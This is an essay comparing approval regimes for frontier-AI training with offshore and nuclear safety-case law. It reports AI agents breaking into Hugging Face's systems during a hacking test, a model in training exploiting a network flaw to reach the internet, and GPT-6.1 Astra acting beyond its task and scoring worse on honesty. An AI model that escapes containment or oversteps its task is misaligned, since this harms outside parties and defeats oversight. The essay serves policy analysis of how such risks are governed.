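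Under OpenAI's guidelines, the company's own managers would decide whether a training run could proceed. Several senior people would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's use inside the company or its public release, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

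Even so, OpenAI has now agreed that training can be dangerous enough to wait for a written safety argument, so the remaining disagreement is over who may reject that argument. A chief scientist with a veto knows the model far better than an official, but works for a company that loses ground to competitors with every week of delay. An official doesn't have this conflict of interest, but would rely on documents that the company wrote.

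Altman and Brockman went a little further about two months later. They proposed that companies should prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set level of capability, but left open how to enforce this and what role governments might have. They wanted to measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist admits that these scores are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify the ones OpenAI has published. A regulator could hardly base a permit on such a threshold, because only the applicant can measure it.

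OpenAI also has a commercial interest in rules that subject its rivals to the same delays it faces. Anderljung and colleagues recognised that licensing could burden new entrants and suggested that governments help smaller organisations with the cost.

### The record of companies' own plans

Supporters of requiring permission point to the safety plans that companies have written without needing a regulator's approval. The most detailed evidence is the study by Stelling and colleagues, which found a median score of 18% across twelve companies. The researchers scored each plan from 0% to 100% on every criterion, gave lower marks for wording that left the company discretion, and weighted four areas equally: finding risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and eight of the twelve companies scored 20% or less.

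None of the twelve companies scored above 10% on committing to look for kinds of danger it had not already listed, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Seven scored zero on internal audit, which means that many of the plans gave no independent person the job of checking whether the company followed them.

xAI's safety plan shows how easily a company can change its own limits. The draft included specific capability thresholds, but xAI removed them from the final version in August 2025. By then it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. Under an acceptance model, xAI could still have changed its draft, but it would have had to persuade a regulator that the change was reasonable.

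Stelling and colleagues checked whether a plan contained a commitment without judging its quality, so a company could score well with a badly placed threshold. Their organisation, SaferAI, had also helped write the plan of G42, which came third. AI Lab Watch, another project that grades developers, used broader evidence and gave Meta 5%, compared with 21% in Stelling and colleagues' scoring. The exact ranking is therefore doubtful, but none of this suggests that the plans are strong.

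A critic of approval can also answer that low scores don't show what a regulator would achieve. If an official demanded more specific plans, companies would presumably write them and score higher, but the plans could still be wrong about the danger. The study shows that voluntary plans could be much better, but it had no group of approved AI developers to compare with these twelve, so it can't show whether a regulator would improve the companies' conduct as well as their documents.

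Even Anthropic, the company with the best score, later weakened its central promise. The researchers had graded its May 2025 policy. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with a version that dropped the pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Supporters of permission object that a company can remove self-imposed duties when they become burdensome, which may be just when the public needs them.

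Anthropic had a reasonable case for dropping its pledge. If a careful developer pauses alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the public may be no safer. Anthropic could also still choose to wait without the pledge. According to InfoCom, it later delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents. But if competition makes unilateral promises unrealistic, the argument for a rule that binds everyone is stronger.

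### The break-in at Hugging Face and the pauses that followed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. During the test, the agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A regulator who controlled only public release would have had no occasion to object, because the harm happened during testing. Hugging Face was not part of the test, yet it bore a risk that OpenAI had taken.

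OpenAI responded forcefully, though no regulator required it to. The company scaled up its models more slowly, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It was also concerned by early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It isolated untrusted code more strictly and monitored more of its models' activity, which caused significant costs and delays.

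On 20 September, a model in training exploited a network configuration flaw and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. The same month, the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, reports that the model had performed worse than its predecessor in honesty tests and sometimes went beyond its task without asking the user.

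This is the best evidence that a developer can keep exercising judgement under a filing regime, but it has two weaknesses. OpenAI tightened its controls in August and still had another escape in September, so it misjudged what was sufficient at least once. Altman also described withholding GPT-6.1 Astra as a normal business decision, because the model would not have been good for users, and a company needs little sense of public duty to hold back a poor product. A harder test would be whether a developer withholds a model that customers love and that mainly endangers other people.

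Supporters of permission have to explain why a regulator would have done better. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that internal use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests before deployment had missed. A regulator who relied on the same tests might have approved the model. A regulator might also have approved OpenAI's plan for the July hacking test because the company meant to contain its agents. It would probably have prevented the break-in only if it had engineers who could find the hole in the containment, or had made OpenAI hire outsiders to look for it.

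OpenAI has since given outsiders some access voluntarily, signing agreements with four independent assessors in November, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask the assessors to leave confidential information out of their published reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors may well find problems that a ministry would miss, but OpenAI chose them and decides how much they see.

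### Responsibility before harm

Supporters of requiring a regulator's permission answer Robens by arguing that a company's responsibility is worth little if nobody can enforce it before harm occurs. Under a filing regime, the company must judge the risk and act on its judgement, but if it judges badly, the public can often do nothing until something goes wrong. After a catastrophe, compensation would be a poor remedy for much of the damage, even if the company could pay it.

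On this view, the responsibility that critics want to protect depends mostly on the company's good intentions. A permission rule gives the public a firmer safeguard because someone outside the company can refuse permission. The rule need not replace the company's other duties. Carpenter and Ezell note that in many industries approval exists alongside liability for damages and other forms of regulation.

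This answer is strongest against the critics' worry about who pays afterwards, because a claim against a bankrupt company is worth little to the victims. It is weaker against the worry about how people in the company think. If engineers look less hard for dangers because an official has passed their plan, harm becomes more likely, and the regulator has to catch at least as much as the engineers miss as a result. That seems achievable for dangers that both sides know how to test for. But the engineers may be the only people able to notice the kinds of failure that OpenAI discovered only by using its own model, and a permission rule that made them less watchful could leave the public worse off.

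## The case that a regulator can accept a plan and leave the duty with the company

A third position holds that a country can give a regulator the power to refuse a company's plan without weakening the company's sense of duty, whereas critics of approval and supporters of permission often assume that a country must trade one for the other. The law makes the company wait for an official decision on its plan, but leaves the company with the whole duty to control the risk, both before and after the decision. Britain and Norway regulate offshore oil and gas in roughly this way, and the international rules for nuclear power are based on the same idea.

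### Why Lord Cullen wanted acceptance

The Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988 killed 167 people and destroyed a major oil platform in the North Sea, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Lord Cullen's report, published in November 1990, made 106 recommendations, and the government immediately accepted all of them. The central recommendations were that operators write a safety case for each installation and submit it to a single regulator. No new installation should start operating until the regulator had accepted its case, according to the minister's summary in Hansard (1990), the record of parliamentary debates.

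Some people objected that formal acceptance went further than the rules for dangerous sites on land. Barrell, then head of HSE's offshore division, replied in 1992 in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*. He argued mainly that it would be inconsistent for the authorities to require an offshore operator to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate and then not decide whether it had succeeded. He added that offshore workers were exceptionally vulnerable and deserved the extra assurance. Lord Cullen had also wanted tough standards for acceptance, because he expected them to be one of the main pressures for improvement.

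Barrell was just as firm that responsibility for safety lay "first and foremost with operators themselves", because only they could develop and run effective systems on their own platforms. He explained that writing the safety case would force managers at every level to work out what could go wrong on their installation. This understanding was one of the main justifications for the regime, and the safety case was not primarily a tool for surveillance. The minister likewise told Parliament that Lord Cullen's report confirmed where responsibility for safety must lie (Hansard, 1991). On this account, the regulator's decision supports the company's judgement by giving the company somebody to convince.

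An early report from BP gives this account some support. M. J. Wendes, a member of the company's team for implementing the Cullen report, described its safety assessments in a paper in *Proposed Offshore Safety Cases*. BP had to assess 28 installations at once during an industry-wide shortage of experts. A central team began the work and then handed it to the groups that ran each installation. Wendes reported that the results were starting to help BP decide which faults to fix. However, this is BP's description of its own work, and the company had been investing in such methods for some years before the law required them.

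### Dangerous sites on land

The onshore rules required operators to submit a safety report to HSE but did not require HSE to accept it. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 workers in 1974, and a plant at Seveso in Italy released dioxin in 1976. A European directive followed, and Britain put it into effect through regulations of 1984, known as CIMAH. Mansfield, a risk assessor, wrote that no degree of acceptance was understood or implied, though HSE commented on reports that seemed inadequate. Barrell said the onshore rules required companies to give certain information, while the offshore rules required them to prove they had met certain safety objectives.

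In other respects the two kinds of document were similar. Mansfield thought both had to identify what could go wrong, estimate its likelihood and severity, and show that there were adequate safeguards and emergency plans. The main difference was in the sites they covered. He compared an offshore installation to a hotel, heliport, dock, refinery, power station and drilling unit on one island, often smaller than a football field. Its workers lived there, so they were exposed to its hazards for about twice as many hours a year as workers on land. In a serious fire they might have no safe place to go except the sea.

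The case for acceptance therefore rested on how badly an accident could harm people who could not get away, rather than on a belief that oil companies were less trustworthy than chemical companies. Mansfield noted that accidents onshore, where companies only had to file a report, could also harm people in nearby housing. Those people had some other protection, such as distance from the plant, the fire brigade and planning controls on nearby building.

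Frontier AI resembles the platform in this respect. People can't move away from a cyberattack on the hospital they depend on, and planners can't keep them at a safe distance from a model. Barrell's argument about vulnerability therefore seems to apply to them, but his argument about logic applies only if developers can demonstrate safety.

### How British offshore law divides the work

The current British rules are *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. They make the operator of a production platform, or the owner of a mobile rig, the duty holder. For oil and gas, the regulator is formally HSE and the Secretary of State acting jointly.

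**The company writes the safety case.** Under regulation 16, the duty holder must include enough detail in the case to show that it has an adequate management system and arrangements for audit, that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, and that it has taken or will take suitable measures to control the risks. Regulation 7(5) requires an operator to take account of its "primary responsibility" for controlling major accident risks when it writes its company-wide prevention policy.

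The regulator can comment before the company commits to a design. Under regulation 15, the operator of a planned production platform sends the regulator an outline early enough to use any comments it makes within three months. The operator must take these comments into account, but it still produces the design.

An independent verifier must also examine the parts of the installation whose failure could cause a major accident, or which exist to prevent one. Regulation 2(7) bars verifiers from examining anything they have been responsible for. If the verifier has reservations about the examination scheme or the list of critical parts, regulation 9 requires the company to record them. This makes the verifier harder to silence than an engineer who has told only her manager about her doubts. The verifier can't stop the platform from operating, though, so the regulator still decides whether it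 may operate.

**Specialists test the case.** HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2021) sets out the procedure. An assessment manager first reviews the case and can send it back within about two weeks if it has little prospect of acceptance. Otherwise, specialists in different subjects each read their assigned parts. A specialist who finds a problem writes it up as an "assessment issue", and the company must respond formally. The specialist returns unsatisfactory answers. A separate decision maker then considers the recommendation, signs a declaration and decides. HSE aims to finish within 180 days for a production platform and 90 days for a mobile rig.

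Under this procedure, HSE identifies the weakness, and the company has to work out how to fix it and revise the case. But critics of approval may worry about the instruction that specialists need not reassess information HSE has accepted before. This saves time, but it could allow an old mistake to survive several rounds of review, especially if the company also assumes that somebody has already checked the information.

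The regulator either accepts or refuses a company's safety case. The definitions in the 2015 Regulations do not include acceptance, so its meaning has to come from what the case must demonstrate. The regulator must be satisfied that the company has found the hazards and that its measures are suitable. Under regulation 26, it can also forbid operation if it thinks the proposed measures would not meet the law's requirements.

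Before accepting a plan, British officials must therefore judge both whether the company has a credible method and whether its safeguards are good enough. The second judgment brings them some way towards endorsing the plan's contents, though they do not have to decide that the safeguards are the best available or choose them for the company. The boundary between accepting a plan and endorsing its contents is unclear, and Smallman (1994), in *Offshore Safety Management Systems*, listed acceptance among the concepts that caused problems in the original regulations.

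### Which changes have to wait

A platform changes constantly, and a regulator who had to accept every change would soon be running it. The 2015 Regulations deal with this by asking for different kinds of decision on different events:

| What the company wants to do | Notice it must give | What it needs from the regulator | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a production platform | Six months | Acceptance of the case | 17 |
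| Bring in a mobile rig | Three months | Acceptance of the case | 18 |
| Dismantle a fixed platform | Three months | Acceptance of the revised case | 20 |
| Make a material change to the case | Usually three months | Acceptance of the revision | 24 |
| Drill a well | 21 days | No objection | 21 |
| Make a minor revision to the case | None | Nothing | 2 and 24 |
| Act against a significant increase in major accident risk | None, but it must report within 24 hours | Nothing | 29 |

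The regulator can shorten the notice periods for the first five. If it doesn't respond, the company must wait on any of the first four but can go ahead with a well. The same regime thus requires the regulator to accept the standing arrangements, but uses something close to filing, with a power to object, for the individual jobs done under them.

This partly answers the complaint that approval freezes a plan. A company facing a sudden danger can make the platform safer without asking anyone first. But a permanent improvement that counts as a material change normally has to wait three months, even if it is obviously beneficial, unless the regulator agrees to a shorter period. An oil company may find that wait tolerable, but the definition of a material change would matter a great deal to an AI developer that releases several models a year.

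After acceptance, the company must still thoroughly review its case at least every five years and send the regulator a summary, under regulation 23. Under regulation 25, the regulator can direct the company to revise the case at any time, but must explain why each revision is necessary. If the regulator doesn't accept the revision, it can suspend the whole case, and the platform may not operate during the suspension.

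### The duty to follow the plan and the duty above it

Regulation 28 requires the company to follow the procedures and arrangements in its accepted case that may affect people's safety or the environment. Failing to do so can be a crime, but the company has a defence if following the procedure would not have been in the best interests of people's health and safety and there was no time to revise the case. People on the platform are therefore expected to notice when their own plan has become dangerous.

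Under Regulation 29, if one of the company's activities significantly increases the risk of a major accident, the company must reduce that risk to as low a level as is reasonably practicable, and must suspend the activity if necessary. It can't defend itself by pointing out that the accepted case didn't mention the danger.

"Reasonably practicable" is an old standard in British safety law. Barrell explains that a company may weigh a risk against the time, trouble, cost and physical difficulty of avoiding it. It can decline a precaution only if these are so disproportionate to the risk that it would be unreasonable to insist. The company must also prove that it has done everything reasonably practicable. Suppose a platform's accepted safety case includes one fire wall, and the operator later learns that a cheap second wall would protect the sleeping quarters from a newly discovered hazard.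 The operator would still have a duty to consider the second wall, even though the regulator had accepted the case with one.

Under these rules, a company that does only what its accepted plan requires may therefore be breaking the law. However, a regulator may be unwilling to prosecute a company for an inadequate plan that the regulator itself accepted.

### What Norway's regulator says its consent means

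Norway's offshore regulator, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), agrees with Robens about the danger of approval. *Safety and Responsibility*, Havtil's guide to the Norwegian system, says that official approval "would involve a transfer of responsibility from the companies to the government". It argues that each company must be responsible for its own operations because only the company has the detailed knowledge, authority and resources to make them safe. It adds that trying to govern the business in detail could make companies less aware of their responsibilities.

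Yet companies need Havtil's consent before exploration drilling, putting a facility into use, making major modifications, or using a facility beyond its design life. Havtil reconciles this with its view of approval by limiting what consent means. By giving consent, Havtil expresses confidence that the company "can execute the planned activity in a prudent manner" and within the regulations. It does not approve "a facility, equipment, components, procedures, qualifications or the like".

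Many mobile rigs also need an "acknowledgement of compliance" before they can work in Norwegian waters. Havtil describes this too as an expression of confidence, with the same disclaimer. It bases its decision on the applicant's information about the rig's technical condition and the company's organisation, and verifies some of this through random checks. The acknowledgement simplifies later applications for consent, but does not by itself give the right to begin work.

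Neither a consent nor an acknowledgement has a fixed expiry date, but under Norwegian law both depend on facts that the company must keep true. A company that finds it no longer meets the preconditions for a consent must correct the problem on its own initiative. An acknowledgement ceases to be valid if its preconditions change or the application contained errors, according to Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Guidelines Regarding the Framework Regulations* (2022), which Havtil issued under its former name. The Norwegian Shipowners' Association's *Handbook for Acknowledgement of Compliance (AoC)* (2024) explains that the contents of an application for consent also bind the company and give inspectors a standard to check it against.

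Norway therefore has approval in the broad sense, though Havtil rejects endorsement of particular equipment and procedures. This distinction is useful, but a disclaimer can't ensure that companies observe it. An acknowledgement covers technical conditions, analyses, maintenance programmes and parts of the management system, and a rig manager who receives one could easily take it as official endorsement of all of these.

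Norway's treatment of technical standards fits less easily with its principle. Most of its rules set a level of safety and let the company choose how to reach it. But official guidelines recommend particular standards, many written by the industry, and a company that adopts one can normally assume it has met the requirement. A company that prefers another method must document that it works at least as well. The easiest choice is therefore to adopt the recommended standard without asking whether it suits the installation, and to that extent the authorities have made that judgement for the company.

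The Norwegian system also relies more on trust than the British one. The Norwegian Shipowners' Association notes that Britain requires an independent verifier for a mobile rig, while Norway lets the responsible company decide how independent its checks should be. Havtil calls trust between employers, employees and government a precondition for its model, and warns that deteriorating trust could lead to more detailed control. Companies and unions meet regularly with Havtil to discuss the rules and the main safety problems. Copying the wording of a Norwegian consent would not reproduce these relationships, which took many years to build, and frontier AI has nothing comparable yet.

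### Prime responsibility in nuclear power

Even under full licensing, the duty can stay with the company, as it does in nuclear power. The first of the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) gives prime responsibility for safety to the person or organisation responsible for the activity that creates the radiation risk. The agency adds that a licence holder keeps this responsibility throughout the life of a facility and cannot delegate it.

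Article 7 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty adopted in 1994, requires each member country to have a licensing system and to prohibit anyone from operating a nuclear installation without a licence. Article 9 requires each country to ensure that prime responsibility for the installation's safety rests with the licence holder. The countries that negotiated the treaty evidently saw no contradiction between licensing a company and holding it responsible for safety.

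The licence holder has "prime" responsibility for safety, but the state is responsible too. The treaty's preamble reaffirms that responsibility for nuclear safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over the installation, and Article 9 requires the state to ensure that the licence holder meets its own responsibility. Neither the regulator nor the company can excuse its own neglect by pointing to the other. Separate rules on nuclear liability determine who pays after an accident.

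The nuclear principle supports the third position less strongly than British offshore law does, because it assigns responsibility to the company without showing how to keep it there. A licensing agency can write conditions so detailed that the company has little left to judge, even though the company's responsibility remains prime in law. The American reactors that the Kemeny Commission examined show how a licensed industry can come to treat compliance as safety.

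### The features that keep ownership with the company

Offshore law suggests that a legislature would have to add to the bare principle. The company should write the plan, because looking for hazards is much of what owning a risk involves. If the regulator supplied a list of hazards, it would be responsible for whatever the list left out. Having the company write the plan achieves little, though, if it hires consultants to produce a document that its own staff never use. BP moved the work to the people running each installation, which is closer to what Barrell had in mind. A regulator could test for this by questioning those people rather than whoever wrote the plan.

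The plan should also bind the company. Under a filing regime such as SB 53, binding companies to their plans rewards vague promises, but requiring the regulator's acceptance can prevent this. British operators must give enough detail to show that their measures are suitable, so the regulator can refuse a safety case that is too vague to test. This is probably the clearest advantage of acceptance over filing, and the regulator doesn't need to know more about the technology than the company does.

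It is harder to make sure that officials test the company's argument without designing its safeguards. The British practice of pointing out a problem and leaving the company to solve it helps, as does the duty to give reasons for demanding a revision. But Lord Cullen also wanted minimum standards, and Mansfield reported that the proposed regulations included numerical criteria for the refuge where workers shelter during an emergency. Barrell answered that the company should decide what refuge its installation needed and then prove it adequate, though not everything would be negotiable. A few firm limits set by the state seem compatible with leaving the company responsible for the rest.

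A regulator also needs expertise to test an argument. HSE's offshore division had about 100 staff in April 1991 and 226 a year later, including 108 inspectors, and it aimed for about 400 by April 1994. The government planned to raise the division's budget from £13 million to £35 million over four years. A regulator without such staff would tend either to accept any argument that sounded plausible or to use a checklist instead. An AI regulator would oversee far fewer companies than HSE did, but it would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the developers.

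Finally, the company's general duties must still apply after the regulator accepts its plan, as they do under regulation 29. Otherwise the company would only have to follow the plan, and would not have to keep checking whether it was still good enough. For AI, a legislature would have to word such a duty so that a court could apply it. This is harder than it is for building sites or oil platforms, where British courts have long experience of deciding what is reasonably practicable.

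### Whether staff behave as the law assumes

These features show that a regulator can approve a plan without taking the legal duty away from the company. Parliament can decide who has the duty, and in British offshore law it has clearly given it to the company. But the Robens committee was worried about attitudes, which the law can't dictate. When an alarm sounds that the accepted safety case doesn't mention, a supervisor may remember that the duty is her company's and still assume that one of HSE's specialists would have asked about the alarm if it mattered.

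Barrell wrote that there was a limit to what regulation or enforcement could achieve, and that success depended in the end on the quality of management and the commitment of the workforce. In 1992 his division hoped that safety cases would lead to a more creative approach to safety than the older habit of compliance. HSE set out to check this prediction with a formal evaluation in 1995.

A researcher could test the prediction using the regulations' own provisions. She could count how often operators revise their cases on their own initiative and how often the regulator has to direct them to. An operator that improves its case only when told to has left the judgement to the regulator, regardless of what the law says. The researcher could also check how many operators suspend risky work under regulation 29 before an inspector raises the issue, and whether operators act on their verifiers' reservations.

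It would be hard to isolate the effect of regulator acceptance by comparing offshore platforms, which needed it, with the onshore sites of the 1980s, which did not. The dangers, working conditions and safety cultures also differed, and offshore workers lived on top of the hazard.

The nuclear principle faced a harsher test in 2011, when three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi melted down. Japan had belonged to the Convention on Nuclear Safety for more than a decade, so on paper the plant's operator had prime responsibility for safety. The accident's investigators had to determine whether it had acted accordingly.

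## What accident inquiries and studies show about companies with approved plans

Supporters and critics of approval disagree about whether companies take less care once a regulator has approved their plans. Official accident inquiries bear on this question, including the 2012 report of the independent commission that Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed to investigate the Fukushima accident. For each accident, the useful questions are what the regulator had approved, whether the company relied on that approval, and whether the inquiry blamed approval itself or the officials who had reviewed the plan carelessly.

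### Fukushima and the operator's influence on the rules

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran Fukushima Daiichi under a government licence. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and a tsunami then flooded most of its backup generators, so the staff could not cool the reactors.

Japan's regulators had approved the reactors. According to the Diet commission, the Nuclear Safety Commission had also told power companies that they need not plan for a long loss of all electricity at a plant. It then asked the companies to explain in writing why such planning was unnecessary, so the regulator's reasoning came partly from the companies.

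TEPCO does not seem to have relied on its licence in the way Robens feared, with managers no longer noticing dangers because an official had passed the plant. The Diet commission found that both TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami as high as the ground the plant stood on could cause a total loss of electricity. TEPCO's managers did little about it, and the regulators did not make them do more. International law required Japan to place prime responsibility on TEPCO, but this made no visible difference.

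TEPCO also resisted new safety rules. The Diet commission thought this was partly because they would interfere with the plant's operation and weaken the company's position in possible lawsuits. A company that expects courts to judge it by official standards has a reason to keep those standards low.

The Japanese parliament's commission on the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator. It wanted a properly independent regulator rather than an end to licensing.

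### Montara and the thirty-minute approval

On 21 August 2009, oil and gas burst from a well at the Montara platform, about 250 kilometres off north-western Australia. All 69 people there escaped, but the well leaked for just over ten weeks. It was the Australian offshore industry's worst blowout. The operator was an Australian subsidiary of the Thai oil company PTTEP.

The operator worked under an acceptance model that was demanding on paper. The regulator, the Northern Territory's Department of Resources, had to accept the company's own management plan for the well, which had to follow "good oilfield practice". The company then needed separate approval before each step that physically changed the well, such as drilling it or closing it temporarily.

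Approval was easy to get. *Report of the Montara Commission of Inquiry* (Borthwick, 2010) found that the department considered only one of its officials technically able to assess applications, and that his superior largely rubber-stamped his recommendations. In March 2009 the company asked to close the well with special caps instead of a cement plug, and got preliminary approval in 30 minutes. The company had noted on an internal form that using one of these caps would save US$50,000 in rig time. The manufacturer later told the inquiry that it had not intended the caps as barriers against a blowout. The official could have learned this by asking for the manufacturer's instructions.

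In July the department took six days to approve a drilling programme that would leave the well open to the air for at least 36 hours with only one permanent barrier. The regulators in Victoria and Western Australia told the inquiry that they would probably have refused the programme.

Yet the company did not do what it had promised, so these approvals did not directly cause the blowout. It never pressure-tested the cement at the bottom of the well, although the cementing had plainly gone wrong. It installed only one of the two caps. In August it removed that cap to clean corroded threads, decided not to put it back, and did not tell the department. The well blew out 15 hours after the removal. Borthwick concluded that the accident would most likely not have happened if the company had followed the approved practices and its own standards.

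It is therefore hard to say that the company relied on its approvals. A manager who trusted the regulator's judgement about barriers would have wanted them in place. PTTEP's managers seem to have treated approval as a formality and then changed the work when it suited them. Borthwick wrote that the company dealt with the department as if it were a "soft touch", and he thought the department's minimal oversight had contributed to the company's poor practices.

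The department also relied on PTTEP. The department's technical official took good oilfield practice to mean whatever the industry generally accepted, and he did not check whether applications met the company's own standards. Critics of approval predict this kind of circular trust. However, PTTEP fell short of even minimal compliance. It was also careless about many matters the regulator had not approved, so it is doubtful that it would have thought harder without a regulator.

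### What the Montara inquiry blamed

Borthwick blamed careless review, describing the department's assessments as a "tick and flick" exercise. The official who signed the approvals agreed with that description. The inquiry found that regulators' legal powers were largely sufficient but the department had failed to use them.

Most of the Montara commissioner's remedies would make approval stricter. He wanted at least two tested barriers whenever a well was not producing, with senior people certifying each barrier and sending the certificate to the regulator within 24 hours. He also wanted officials to give approval in writing, except in a true emergency, and to check afterwards that companies had kept their promises. The inquiry made 105 recommendations. The Australian Government accepted 92 and implemented them, according to its *Montara Commission of Inquiry* page.

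The inquiry's account of older Australian rules suggests that detailed rules are not always worse than a company's own plan. Until 2004, operators had to pressure-test the cement and use cement plugs when they temporarily closed a well. At Montara the company did neither. An expert report that the conservation group WWF submitted to the inquiry argued that the temporary closure met neither the old standards nor good practice, and that the department's criteria for approving it were unclear.

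Borthwick thought the move away from fixed standards might have gone too far, but he opposed a return to detailed rules for everything, for much the same reasons as Lord Cullen. The department's official badly needed something to compare the application with, and a few firm minimum standards would have provided it.

One finding supports the critics' worry that officials will defend their own decisions. The department routinely gave quick preliminary approval and completed the formal decision later. Borthwick warned that this could put considerable pressure on officials to confirm an approval even if closer review showed reasons to reject it.

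NOPSA, Australia's offshore safety regulator, also made a version of Robens' argument to the inquiry. Officials in Western Australia attended companies' meetings about hazards so that they could question the people doing the work. NOPSA objected that officials who helped develop a proposal could not judge it independently afterwards, and that attending would dilute the principle that those who create risks are responsible for protecting people from them.

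Borthwick thought the benefits outweighed these dangers. After watching PTTEP's managers give evidence, he believed that listening to people discuss their work would reveal risks that a written plan would not. He suggested that regulators keep their dealings at arm's length and tell companies in writing that an official's presence at a meeting did not imply approval. The written notice is a sensible precaution, but it works only if companies believe it.

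Responsibility could also get lost among several authorities. The national environment department had approved the oilfield's development in 2003, and NOPSA oversaw workers' safety there, but both left the integrity of the wells to the Northern Territory. Borthwick considered this reasonable given how the law divided the work. As a result, only one official examined the well plans, even though three authorities oversaw Montara. In a typical year, the Northern Territory collected about A$2.2 million in petroleum fees but budgeted less than A$1 million for regulating the industry.

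Approval did little to ensure that the company could pay for the harm. The same official told the inquiry that he generally left operators to decide whether their insurance was adequate, and he was not certain their policies would compensate fishermen for a spill. PTTEP agreed to fund the clean-up, but another company might not have been able to. Fines were also a weak deterrent. The penalty for continuing work on a well with an uncontrolled hazard was A$5,500, while a drilling rig cost roughly $500,000 to $1 million a day.

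### BP's plan for an oil spill

A careless review can also leave a company with an unusable plan. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and BP's well then leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. The year before, the US Minerals Management Service had approved BP's plan for responding to oil spills in the Gulf. The plan covered what BP would do after a spill, so its defects made the response worse but did not cause the explosion.

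The national commission that President Obama appointed to investigate the Deepwater Horizon spill found that BP's plan listed walruses and seals, which do not live in the Gulf, among the animals at risk. The plan also named as an adviser a wildlife expert who had died several years earlier, and claimed that BP's contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. The well leaked about 60,000 barrels a day at its worst, yet skimming ships recovered only a few per cent of the oil.

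These mistakes suggest that the plan was written to meet a requirement, and that nobody at BP had read it intending to use it. Several other large oil companies had submitted almost identical plans. This is strong evidence that the plans were written for the assessor, but weaker evidence that approval changed BP's behaviour, since a company that copies a template will presumably do so whether an official approves the result or just files it.

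The national commission wanted the government to examine such plans more rigorously and involve other agencies, including the Coast Guard. An official who knew the Gulf would have noticed that walruses didn't belong in the plan. The important mistake was the unrealistic estimate of how much oil ships can recover, which takes more expertise to notice.

### Pike River and the absence of a gate

The methane explosion that killed 29 men in New Zealand's Pike River coal mine in November 2010 shows what can happen when no official has to approve a company's safety arrangements. A 1992 law in the Robens tradition made the company responsible for managing the mine's hazards, but the company could start producing coal without a regulator accepting those arrangements.

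The Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy reported in 2012 that the company had pushed for production before the mine was ready. The main ventilation fan was underground, which the commission believed had never happened before in a gassy coal mine. In the 48 days before the explosion, there were 21 reports of methane at explosive levels, and managers did not act on them.

Pike River had no approved safety plan, so nobody there could have taken comfort from one. People in the mine noticed the danger and recorded it, but the company put coal production first. One mine cannot refute the claim that approval makes companies complacent, but it shows that a company can be just as careless when it alone is responsible for the risk.

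The Royal Commission also criticised the Department of Labour for assuming that the company was obeying the law despite ample evidence that it was not. It thought the department should have prohibited the mine from operating until its safety systems were adequate. New Zealand's inspectors had the kind of power to stop dangerous work that critics of approval favour, but did not use it in time. By 2010 the department had only two mines inspectors, so a defender of Robens can say that his system never got a fair trial, as a defender of approval can say about Montara.

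### What inquiries leave out

Governments appoint inquiries after disasters, so these reports don't describe companies whose approved plans worked. In an industry where every well or reactor needs approval, every accident will happen to a company that has approval, even if approval prevents many other accidents. Counting these accidents therefore cannot show whether approval makes companies more or less careful.

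Inquiries are better at explaining how a particular safeguard failed than at testing the effect of approval itself. After Fukushima, Montara and Deepwater Horizon, investigators criticised regulators for being too close to companies or too easily satisfied by them, but none recommended abolishing approval. This does not prove that approval is harmless, since a commission that finds a weak regulator will naturally ask for a stronger one. But these accidents give little direct support to the critics' central claim that even a diligent regulator's approval weakens a company's sense of responsibility.

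### Britain's offshore safety cases in 1995

Surveys and statistics can include companies that had no disaster. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) brought together five studies of the regime that followed Piper Alpha. HSE carried out two from its own assessment records and hired Aberdeen University researchers for the other three, so that people would answer more frankly. The researchers interviewed 78 managers, surveyed companies about their costs, and gave questionnaires to workers flying offshore, 1,102 of whom replied.

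**Managers generally thought the rules had helped.** Of the 21 companies with duties under the regulations, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Another ten gave most of the credit to Lord Cullen's report. The researchers found little sign of reluctant compliance, except at one drilling company. One manager said the regulations had forced his company to go back to first principles.

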